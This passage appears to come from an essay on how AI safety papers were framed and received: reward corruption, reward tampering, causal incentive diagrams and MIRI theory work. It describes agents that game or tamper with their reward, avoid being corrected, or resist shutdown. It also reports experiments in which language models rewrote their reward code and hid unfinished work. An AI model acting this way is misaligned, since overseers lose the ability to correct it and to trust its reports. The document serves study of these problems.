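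In the first of these theorems, Everitt and colleagues prove that if every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half of the maximum. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. In one possible world, both observations are correct. In another, showering is worth 0 and baking is worth 1, but corruption reverses them, so the robot observes the same rewards. If it showers for 100 steps, it earns 100 in the first world and nothing in the second. If it divides its time equally, it earns 50 in each. No strategy can guarantee more than 50, although an agent that knew which world it was in could earn 100, so the robot's regret is at least 50 in one of them.

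Knowing that only a few states are corrupt does not solve the problem either. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which an agent that reasons about corruption and tries to maximise the true reward does as badly as one that maximises the observed reward, because neither can learn which states are corrupt. With 400 states that might be corrupt, both agents can miss out on 1 − 1/400, or 0.9975, of a possible reward of 1 at every step.

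### Other sources of evidence, and choosing at random

One solution is to give the agent better data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns what a state is worth only by being in that state, so it never gets evidence against the false reward in the shower. A robot that could ask someone in the kitchen about showering would have independent evidence. If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true value by observing that value from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* different states (five if *q* is two). In the second case, correct reports will outnumber false ones.

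Everitt and colleagues think that two kinds of data could realistically meet this condition: stories, which can describe almost any situation, and careful human evaluations that the agent receives in a safe place such as the laboratory. They are less confident about CIRL, because the robot mostly learns about nearby states from a person's actions. Some safety researchers had argued that a CIRL robot would be immune to the problem, since it treats its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them. Everitt and colleagues reply with a case in which the robot misperceives the person's actions in one state and can't get evidence about that state from anywhere else. The robot assumes that its perception is sound and stays in that state forever, although the person wants to be elsewhere. They concede that this example is much more elaborate than the one for ordinary reinforcement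 learning, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

If better data is not available, the agent can choose less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues adapt an idea from Jessica Taylor of MIRI, called quantilisation. The agent explores all the states, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold δ, and stays there. If *q* of the *n* states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(*q*/*n*), and the average regret per step is at most

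1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))².

If four of 400 states are corrupt, the square root of the corrupt fraction is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.9. The theorem assumes that high rewards are common, which here means that at least 40 states reach the threshold. At most four of these are corrupt, so the agent has at least a 90% chance of picking an uncorrupted state worth 0.9 or more, which gives it at least 0.81 on average. Its regret is therefore at most 0.19, compared with 0.9975 for the agents that always choose the best-looking state. The bound rises with the number of corrupt states, reaching 0.75 if 100 of the 400 are corrupt.

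Choosing at random helps because a maximising agent seeks out the states where corruption has inflated the reward. But the agent must also be able to stay in any state it chooses, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge is usually possible only in toy problems. They define a version without this requirement, but it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward the agent can edit

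The AGI framing was back by June 2018, when Everitt and Hutter finished a technical report called *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018). In the introduction, they note that many people expect human-level AGI within a few decades and greatly superhuman AGI soon after. Then, under the heading "Controlling AGI", they describe how hard it might be to control a system more intelligent than its makers and compare such a system to a fairy-tale genie that takes wishes too literally.

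A note on the report marks it as superseded by *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019). The new paper's introduction begins by calling reinforcement learning "a general and highly successful framework" and gives chess, self-driving cars and image classifiers as examples. The abstract, however, asks whether a user can keep an arbitrarily intelligent agent under control and whether building safe artificial general intelligence will require a different approach.

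Everitt and Hutter separate two ways of getting reward without doing the task. An agent that exploits a mistake in the reward function, like the one in the boat race, is gaming it. An agent that changes the process that produces the reward is tampering with it. The first version of the paper lists three kinds of tampering, and the revised version of 2021 analyses two:

- Reward function tampering changes the rule that turns events into rewards. An agent might hack the program that calculates its reward, for example.
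- Input tampering leaves the rule alone but feeds it false information. A self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver could appear to have arrived without going anywhere.

The revised paper labels its examples as real or hypothetical. Only one of its four examples of input tampering is real, and it is about people, who use virtual reality partly to trick themselves into feeling that they are somewhere interesting.

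A small gridworld, a game on a board of squares, shows how the first kind works. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and at each step its reward is

*D* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *K* × (rocks in the goal area),

where *D* and *K* are each either +1 or −1. The designer wants diamonds, so *D* should be +1 and *K* should be −1, but the two values start out the wrong way round. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects both. Two other squares let the agent flip the values itself.

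An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets the reward values of both diamonds and rocks to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, but the designer values the result at 1 − 1 = 0.

The remedy is for the agent to judge all future states by the reward function it has now. Everitt and Hutter trace this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and call it current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. If *S*ₜ is the state at time *t*, θₜ the reward function in force at that time and *k* the present, the agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; θₖ) instead of the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; θₜ). The agent gains nothing by flipping *D*, because a diamond would still be worth nothing under its current reward function.

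However, the user's correction also changes the reward function, and the agent's reaction depends on how it plans. One version expects that it will later pursue whatever goal it has at that time. If the user corrected this agent, it would later remove the rocks to make room for diamonds, which is bad under its present reward function. It therefore avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A second version plans as if it will always have its present goal. It has no reason to flip the values or avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

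The second version uses the same idea as *Safely Interruptible Agents*, in which the agent ignores how interruptions will affect its later behaviour. The revised paper suggests that Q-learning may naturally plan like the second version, while some variants of Sarsa may plan like the first. A drawback is that an agent indifferent to changes in its reward function will not protect it from accidents.

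The principle works only under certain conditions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Current-RF optimisation also does not address false inputs. Everitt and Hutter discuss other remedies for these, such as basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what its camera shows.

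The paper's interest in very capable agents shapes its approach as well as its opening. Everitt and Hutter mention that designers could isolate or encrypt the reward function. This would be a sensible precaution for a household robot, and a paper about near-term robots alone might reasonably have focused on such defences. Everitt and Hutter set them aside because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most of them. They also study incentives instead of observed behaviour, partly because incentives indicate what agents far more capable than today's would do.

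### From the preprint to a philosophy journal

*Synthese*, a philosophy journal, published the paper as *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), according to the Australian National University's record. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind had joined as authors. The title changed only in capitalization, but the abstract and keywords were revised too.

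| | First version, 2019 | Published version, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | Can a user keep an "arbitrarily intelligent" agent under control? | Can humans get "arbitrarily capable" agents to do their bidding? |
| Reason it matters | How far reinforcement learning can scale, and how to build safe artificial general intelligence | The same |
| What the paper offers | "Tweaks" to the learning objective | "Design principles" |
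| Keyword for the field | AI safety | AGI safety |
| Keywords dropped or added | Wireheading, delusion box and reward modeling | Decision theory and Bayesian learning |

"Capable" is slightly closer to the vocabulary of machine learning than "intelligent", but the new keyword is a shift away from that vocabulary. At least in this case, journal publication did not remove the AGI framing.

*Synthese* was probably a sympathetic venue. The same volume contained a special issue on decision theory and the future of AI, and the paper suits its theme. The call for that issue began with the growing interest in making the long-term development of AI safe. In their *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"* (2021), Liu, Hartmann and Price write that AI is likely to be one of the biggest technological revolutions in human history. Readers of such an issue would have been less likely than a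 typical machine learning reviewer to ask why anyone should care about artificial general intelligence.

Of the three papers, the two with an AGI framing appeared at a conference on artificial general intelligence and in a philosophy journal, while the one about sensors and bugs appeared at IJCAI, a large general AI conference. This doesn't establish that the framing decided the venue, because IJCAI also accepted *The Off-Switch Game* in the same year, and that paper opens with Turing's superhuman machines. There is also no sign that Everitt and Hutter tried and failed to publish the other two at a machine learning conference.

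Much else changed between the papers:

- The 2016 paper had two authors from one university, and its main theorem concerned a single action. It presented a design that avoids wireheading, provided that its assumptions hold.
- The 2017 paper added three authors from DeepMind. It used Markov decision processes and regret, which reviewers in the field knew well, and combined an impossibility theorem with partial remedies.
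- The reward tampering paper replaced most of this with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how an agent's decisions can affect its utility. Its results are claims about incentives, with no bounds on performance.

Any of these could explain a difference in how reviewers received the papers. IJCAI's reviews are not public, so nobody outside the review process can check whether a referee welcomed the practical examples.

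Alignment researchers read the reward tampering paper. One of the people behind a related project, *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Online*, wrote a forum post, *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms*, that compares the two mathematical approaches. The revised paper in turn borrows the term "uninfluenceable" from Stuart Armstrong and others for a learning process whose expected result does not depend on what the agent does. It also cites Carey's work for the danger that an agent with a faulty model of people may ignore a valid correction. The people in these exchanges already accepted the motivation, so the exchanges are little evidence of how the framing affected anyone else.

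### Tampering by language models

In 2016 a sceptic could have dismissed the chess agent as pure speculation. The boat race was harder to dismiss, but it was a case of gaming rather than tampering, since the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring without changing the scoring itself. Even the gridworld agent could change its reward only because the researchers had included squares for doing so.

Language models later provided evidence of tampering in the strict sense. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming. The early tasks rewarded flattering a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. It then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward. Models that had been through the whole series rewrote this code in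 well under 1% of trials, although nobody had trained them to. Training the models not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The file with the reward code served the same purpose as the squares in the gridworld. The experiment shows that a model can go from gaming to tampering without the superhuman intelligence that the chess example seemed to require. It does not show how often ordinary models would tamper, because Denison and colleagues made the file easy to reach and had already rewarded the model for gaming.

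Evidence has since come from settings that were not designed to produce tampering. In one security evaluation, AI agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. This is not tampering by Everitt and Hutter's definition, because it leaves the scorer unchanged, but it is a useful first step towards gaming the scorer or tampering with it.

These findings are stronger evidence that the problem is not speculative than that the proposed solutions work. Current-RF optimisation is meant for an agent that plans ahead and evaluates each plan with an explicit reward function. Language models usually have no such function available when they run, because the reward is applied during training. The 2021 revision names practical algorithms, and tests in settings where tampering is possible, as the important next step.

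## Incentive diagrams with examples from fairness and recommendation

Everitt and Hutter used causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent would have an incentive to tamper with its reward. The general theory of these diagrams comes from three papers that Tom Everitt wrote between 2019 and 2021 with colleagues, mostly at DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The last, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), appeared at AAAI. Its abstract mentions safety and fairness but not AGI, and its two main examples are a university that predicts students' grades and an algorithm that recommends posts. The same theorems apply to an agent that might resist being switched off.

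### How to read a causal influence diagram

In the diagram, a square stands for the agent's decision, an octagon for its utility, and the remaining nodes for other relevant variables, such as a person's opinions. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent knows that variable when it decides. Every other arrow means that one variable causally affects another. The diagram doesn't show how strong these effects are.

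Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain this with a fitness tracker. A system recommends how many calories a person should eat, and its utility is the person's fitness. Its diagram contains these paths:

- physical activity → fitness
- physical activity → step count → recommendation → fitness
- step count → estimated walking distance → recommendation

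The system can't observe physical activity, so the step count is useful evidence about it. The distance estimate is useless, because the tracker calculates it from the step count, which the system already has.

A rule called d-separation makes this reasoning exact. It uses the graph to determine whether learning one variable could provide information about another. Information can travel along a path in either direction, but what the agent already knows may open or close the path:

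- If a variable on the path passes an influence along, or is a common cause of its two neighbours, knowing it closes the path.
- If two arrows meet at a variable, the path is closed unless the agent knows that variable or something it affects.

The second rule is less intuitive. Suppose either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Normally, the owner learns nothing about burglars from hearing about an earthquake. But once the alarm has sounded, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Two variables are d-connected if at least one path between them is open.

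### Three incentives and their tests

*Agent Incentives* defines several concepts for an agent that makes one decision and makes it optimally. Three of them matter most for the examples.

A variable has value of information if the agent could get higher expected utility by knowing it before deciding. To test for this, one can add an arrow from the variable to the decision and check whether the variable is d-connected to a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The test applies only to variables that the decision does not affect.

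A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. To test for a response incentive, one first deletes the arrows into the decision from any observations that fail the test for value of information, then looks for a path that follows the remaining arrows from the variable to the decision.

An instrumental control incentive exists if the agent can affect its utility by influencing the variable. Let *U* be the agent's utility and *o* what it observes. Let *U*′ be the utility it would get if it kept its actual decision but the variable took the value it would have had under some other decision. There is an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy,

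E[*U*′ | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*].

The test is whether a path follows the arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

Everitt and colleagues prove that these tests are as good as any test based on the graph alone. If a diagram fails one of them, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. If it passes, some choice can, but the actual numbers may not. A designer can therefore use a diagram to rule out an incentive but needs more information to confirm one.

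### The grade predictor

In the fairness example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and the utility is the accuracy of the prediction. The diagram assumes that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. It also assumes that gender affects none of these.

Gender fails the test for value of information, so its arrow to the prediction disappears. High school passes, so the path race → high school → predicted grade remains. The predictor therefore may have an incentive to respond to race, even though race is not one of its inputs, but it has no incentive to respond to the gender input.

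Suppose students from school A get an average university grade of 80 and students from school B get 70. Two racial groups are equally large, but 80% of group 1 attended school A, compared with 30% of group 2. If the university measures accuracy by squared error, the best predictor predicts the school average for each applicant. An applicant from group 2 who attended school B gets a prediction of 70. If their race had been different, they might have attended school A and got a prediction of 80. The average prediction is 78 for group 1 and 73 for group 2.

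Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the high school from the inputs, which eliminates the path from race to the prediction. In the numerical example, the predictor's only remaining input is gender, which is uninformative, so it predicts 75.5 for everybody. This raises the average squared error by 24.75.

The change also gives race a value of information. When school was an input, race added no further information about grades. Without school, adding race as an input would let the predictor output 78 and 73, which removes 6.25 of the added error. If some other input were correlated with race, the predictor would have an incentive to use it. Designers can use the test for value of information to check for this before they build the system.

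The example is closely related to counterfactual fairness, an existing definition in fairness research. A decision is counterfactually fair if changing a person's race or another sensitive attribute would not change it. An earlier graphical test showed only where unfairness was possible, and in this diagram it is possible for both race and gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. They can therefore distinguish unfairness that training encourages from unfairness that an accurate predictor could avoid.

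### The recommender

In the second example, an algorithm chooses a series of posts to maximise clicks. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, but not to make the user's clicks more predictable by showing polarising content. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. This path (posts → influenced opinions → clicks) meets the test for an instrumental control incentive.

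Suppose the algorithm can show ten moderate posts or ten inflammatory ones. The user clicks on 30% of moderate posts and 20% of the first two inflammatory posts, then becomes angrier and clicks on 60% of the remaining inflammatory posts. On average, the moderate series gets 3 clicks and the inflammatory series gets 2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.6 = 5.2, so the algorithm chooses the inflammatory posts. If it showed these posts but the user's opinions stayed as they would have been after the moderate series, it would get only 2 clicks. The difference of 3.2 clicks is the effect of changing the user's opinions.

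The remedy is to reward the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. In the example, the model predicts 3 clicks for the moderate series and 2 for the inflammatory one, so the algorithm chooses the moderate posts. It still has an incentive to show people things they like, but not to change what they like.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. A model trained on whole sessions might learn that inflammatory posts do well late in a session, which would restore the incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on clicks for posts offered individually. Even then, the algorithm might change people's opinions as a side effect, which the concept of an instrumental control incentive does not cover.

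### The same tests for shutdown and reward tampering

*Agent Incentives* briefly applies both new concepts to the problems that Soares, Hadfield-Menell and others had studied.

| Incentive | Main example | Safety counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Response incentive | The applicant's race, which should not affect the prediction | The shutdown button, which should affect what the agent does |
| Instrumental control incentive | The user's opinions | The agent's objective, or the behaviour of the person overseeing it |

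In the first row, the same mathematical property is a fault in one system and a safeguard in the other. In the off-switch game, for example, the robot has a reason to respond to a press by someone who knows whether its action is good, because that press passes the test for value of information. If a coin toss decides the press, it fails the test, and its arrow disappears from the diagram along with the response incentive.

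The control test also applies to the button. If the agent can influence whether someone presses it, and a press affects the agent's utility, the graph has a path from the decision through the button to the utility. In the simplest case, utility indifference removes the incentive by making both outcomes equally valuable, but it leaves the path in place, so the graph alone does not show that the incentive is gone.

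Reward tampering has the same structure as the recommender example. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the path runs from the agent's decision through its future reward function to its utility. Judging every future state by the present reward function removes the last arrow in this path, just as predicting clicks from the user's original opinions does in the recommender's. For the second half of the table, Everitt and colleagues cite Russell's suggestion that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective or its overseer. They conclude that understanding incentives could help people design safe systems "in both the short and long-term".

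### How the examples changed

The AAAI paper combines material from two earlier versions. The second, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), was a paper for a workshop on safe AI. Its first author, Ryan Carey, had also written the objection to the off-switch theorem.

| Version | Fairness example | Safety example | Main incentive concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
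| 2019 preprint | Admissions at Berkeley | A question-answering system | Observation and intervention |
| 2020 workshop paper | Predicting car accidents | A social media feed | Response and control |
| 2021 AAAI paper | Predicting grades | Recommending posts | Value of information, value of control, response and instrumental control |

Research on incentive diagrams used fairness examples from the start. In one real case, Berkeley admitted a larger share of men than women because women had applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One uses it to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other uses it to infer gender and covertly admit fewer women. The first has no incentive to learn an applicant's gender, but the second may have one. Everitt and colleagues were trying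 to explain why the same causal path from gender to admission could be fair at one university and unfair at the other.

The safety example changed much more. The 2019 preprint introduces it through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses, among other uses of powerful AI, a system that only answers questions so that it has little influence on the world. But if such a system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors who trust the prediction may withdraw their money and cause the bankruptcy. A system rewarded for correct answers therefore has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

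Stuart Armstrong had proposed a way to remove this incentive, called a counterfactual oracle. After each question, someone tosses a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer, but the system's reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system later gets a reward if the answer was correct. In the diagram, heads removes the arrow from the world to the reward, and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so the system can't gain reward by using its answer to influence the world.

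By 2020 a social media feed had replaced this system as the example. Carey and colleagues quote Russell's remark that the algorithm behind such a feed "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". Their motivation still comes partly from the literature on advanced AI. In their related work section, they describe incentives as a core concern of AI safety since Omohundro and Bostrom, and list papers on interruptibility, reward corruption and confining AI systems.

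The concepts changed for a separate, technical reason. Under the 2019 definitions, a chess program had an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program could do nothing to cause it. Carey and colleagues wanted to describe the incentives that shape an agent's decisions, so their control incentive also requires that the agent can influence the variable.

This revision did not require a new example. The question-answering system also passes the newer test, because its answer affects the world and the world affects its reward, so it could have appeared in the AAAI paper with the same theorems. The authors don't say why they replaced it. They come closest to explaining any of their choices in the 2019 conclusion, where they call fairness and question-answering incentives "well-established problems". *Agent Incentives* introduces its two examples after asking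 how to choose an objective that leads to "safe and fair behaviour". Saying that they chose the recommender to please reviewers would therefore be a guess. By 2020 recommenders were also a real technology that many people worried about, which is reason enough to use one.

The group used both framings while the theory was still new, rather than moving steadily from AGI towards machine learning. In January 2019, Everitt (2019) gave a talk on the first paper with the subtitle *Towards an Understanding of Powerful Machine Learning Systems*. Five months later, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, used the diagrams to compare proposals for building safe AGI. They presented it at a workshop on AI safety.

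The mathematics suits the AGI framing in one respect, because it assumes a perfectly rational agent. The 2019 preprint describes this assumption as almost always unrealistic, but Everitt and colleagues defend it by calling rational behaviour "an important limit point of increasing intelligence". That defence justifies studying future agents better than it justifies studying a university's grade predictor, which may be unfair because somebody trained it badly. For present systems, the 2020 paper gives a more modest justification, that an agent only has to be "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

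AAAI's acceptance of the final paper is weak evidence about the effect of changing the example, because the formal content changed too. The 2019 preprint, which applied one of its theorems to the question-answering system, had tests for two incentive concepts, whereas the AAAI paper had tests for four. The conference's record lists *Agent Incentives* under the keyword "Safety, Robustness & Trustworthiness", so the fairness example did not make AAAI treat it mainly as a fairness paper.

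### Writing for a safety readership

On forums for alignment researchers, the same authors describe their work in different terms. A 2021 post, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues), begins by calling agent incentives a key problem in AI alignment. It mentions concerns that agents may avoid correction, manipulate users or influence their own learning in inappropriate ways. Of these, only user manipulation was a main example in that year's AAAI paper.

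The framing became more explicit in June 2023, when the group began a series of posts for the Alignment Forum. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* (Everitt, Hammond and colleagues) says that many people consider artificial agents "the primary existential threat from AGI-level technology". It contrasts a misaligned agent with an asteroid, which does not intend to hurt anybody and won't resist being redirected. It then presents *Agent Incentives* as a demonstration that causal models can reveal properties relevant to safety. It lists fairness in hiring among the concepts that depend on causality, alongside deception, harm and intention.

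The forum series gave its audience a different reason to read the same published theorems. MIRI's announcement of *Safely Interruptible Agents* did likewise, but here the authors supplied both framings themselves. A small difference in titles can make such choices look deliberate from outside. The forum series is about "Safe AGI", while the related tutorial at the UAI conference the following month was called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023).

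But the authors also used the AGI framing with other researchers. In a university seminar, Everitt (2022) said that AGI at or above the human level could become humanity's "best friend or worst enemy", and offered causality as a way to reason about the risk. At ICLR, the slides for *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) described the group as working on AGI safety and alignment.

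These researchers call themselves the Causal Incentives Working Group, and they give both motivations on their website. They begin with the aim of designing "safe and fair AI algorithms". Further down, they recommend *Superintelligence* as the book that initiated the field and call their research promising for "a positive post-AGI future". A fairness researcher who looked them up could easily have found out what else motivated them.

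Fairness has been less prominent in the more recent work, which is about what capable agents must know. The ICLR paper shows that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to cope with changes in it. In posts about a later result, Everitt (2025) explains that generalising to new tasks requires less causal knowledge than coping with such changes. His profile describes him as an AGI safety researcher.

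### Did fairness researchers use the work?

Other papers had already used the preprints of *Agent Incentives* by the time it appeared. Everitt and colleagues list applications to value learning, interruptibility, conservative agents, AGI safety frameworks and reward tampering, all of which are safety topics. Everitt co-wrote several of these papers. By their account, the early users came from AI safety, the field whose problems had inspired the theory.

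The clearest use in fairness research came a year later, also at AAAI, in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) ask how a model can be unfair when its training data is not. They compare the average gap between two groups in the model's predictions with the gap in the labels, the correct answers the model trains on. If the gap is larger in the predictions, the model has introduced unfairness.

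One example is a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a test. Among the men, 80% have degrees in mathematics and 20% in statistics, and among the women the percentages are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the men's pass rate is only 0.012 higher than the women's. A model that predicts probabilities reproduces this small gap. But a model that must predict "pass" or "fail", and loses a point for every mistake, predicts that all the mathematicians will pass and all the statisticians will fail, which widens the gap between men and women to 0.6.

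An example about a music course shows the connection with the earlier theory more clearly. Men and women do equally well in the final test, but the model must predict the result from an earlier test that is biased against women. Ten per cent of women with high musical aptitude fail the earlier test, compared with none of the men with high aptitude. The model can't distinguish failures caused by low aptitude from those caused by the bias, so its predictions are on average 0.04 lower for women than for men.

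Ashurst and colleagues prove that, for standard error measures such as squared error, a model can have an incentive to introduce a gap only if access to the sensitive attribute would improve its predictions. They check this condition with the value-of-information test from *Agent Incentives*. The remedy is to give the model each applicant's gender. Its prediction for women who failed the first test then rises from 0.10 to 0.14, and the average gap disappears. Women who passed get a slightly lower prediction, 0.903 instead of 0.905, and might reasonably object.

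The designers removed an input in the grade example but add one here, because the two papers measure unfairness differently. Counterfactual fairness rules out any response to race, whereas the 2022 paper measures whether predictions widen a gap already in the labels.

*Why Fair Labels* shows that the theory can produce results about fairness, but it is not an independent adoption, because Carey and Everitt are two of its four authors. Another, Silvia Chiappa, had already published on causal definitions of fairness. She and Everitt both worked at DeepMind. The first preprint acknowledges her comments, and *Agent Incentives* acknowledges both her and Carolyn Ashurst, the first author of *Why Fair Labels*. Personal contact may have mattered at least as much as the grade predictor example.

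Such contact seems to be uncommon. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They collected papers from 12 conferences, including AAAI, between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their ethics category includes fairness, and their safety keywords include "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem". Only 609, or 9.5%, contained keywords from both fields.

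Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the field labels at random.

They also argue that the links depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors. Just over half of the authors in the network had also used keywords from both fields, so the fields are less separate than the figure of 83.1% suggests.

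If people in the two fields rarely work together, a fairness example alone may not be enough to get fairness researchers to notice a safety paper. But the study measures co-authorship, not reading or citation, so a fairness researcher who found *Agent Incentives* useful and cited it would not add a link to this network.

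## MIRI papers written without superintelligence

*Agent Incentives* could explain the same theorems with a university's grade predictor or with AGI. MIRI researchers have also published theory papers whose abstracts don't mention superintelligence. If the AGI framing was the main obstacle for agent foundations, these papers should have done about as well as the ones on off switches and incentives.

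### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied agents that play a game repeatedly while each tries to learn how the others behave. They proved that play will approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, if two conditions hold. Each agent must act optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs must give positive probability (a "grain of truth") to the strategies the others really use.

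The second condition is hard to meet. An agent that works out the best response to every strategy on a list often arrives at a strategy that isn't on the list, so other agents with the same list will not expect it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response is always on this list, but that stops being true if tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added.

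The solution is a very large class that contains every strategy a computer program could follow, along with the best responses to beliefs about that class. It relies on a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program itself uses the oracle. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle gives each answer half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

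*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* opens with "multiple reinforcement learning agents interacting sequentially in a known environment" and makes no argument about safety. UAI published it in 2016, the same year as *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Two of its three authors worked at MIRI and its subject came from agent foundations, but neither fact prevented acceptance. However, the problem was already well known in game theory, where others had proved several impossibility results about it, so reviewers did not have to be persuaded that it was worth solving.

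The clearest later use of the 2016 paper is *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor. Leike and Taylor also worked on the 2016 paper. The four credit it as the first to solve the grain of truth problem, but add that it "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's version. The earlier work had concentrated on agents that do not know which game they are playing.

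### Logical induction

Standard probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about mathematical facts. One of its laws says that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A reasoner that obeys this law must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that can be unsure of the digit until it has done the calculation.

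"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 20% means a price of 20 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking a limited amount.

If the reasoner keeps giving a 20% probability to each new claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, a trader could sell a share in each claim for 20 cents and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents per share. A logical inductor must therefore move its price towards 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

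Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion and prove that many other desirable properties follow from it. For example, the reasoner learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

MIRI's agenda included logical uncertainty as a topic to study because of superintelligence. *Logical Induction* (2016) instead begins "Every student of mathematics has experienced uncertainty about conjectures" and discusses the twin prime conjecture. A short version appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on theoretical aspects of rationality and knowledge, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017). Philosophers and logicians had discussed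 the problem named in that title for decades. The full paper remained a working paper, but this is little evidence about its framing, because it runs to well over 100 pages and conferences have page limits.

### Cheating Death in Damascus

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) address a long-running dispute in philosophy. They argue that evidential and causal decision theory, "the leading contenders as theories of rational action", both face counterexamples, and they propose functional decision theory instead. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises the three theories. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, and causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Functional decision theory recommends the output of the agent's decision procedure that would have the best effects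 everywhere that procedure is used.

In the story behind the title, Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for you in the city it predicted. Suppose Death's predictions are 99% reliable, survival is worth 1,000 and travelling to Aleppo lowers your payoff by 1. If you follow causal decision theory and plan to stay in Damascus, you should expect Death to be there. Fleeing then looks better, with an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989 against 10 for staying. But once you plan to flee, you should expect Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better, at 990 against 9, so the theory never settles on an answer.

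Functional decision theory takes into account that the prediction depends on the same procedure as your choice. Staying is worth 10 and fleeing is worth 9, so you stay and avoid the journey. Under evidential decision theory you would also stay, but Levinstein and Soares argue that the theory fails in other cases.

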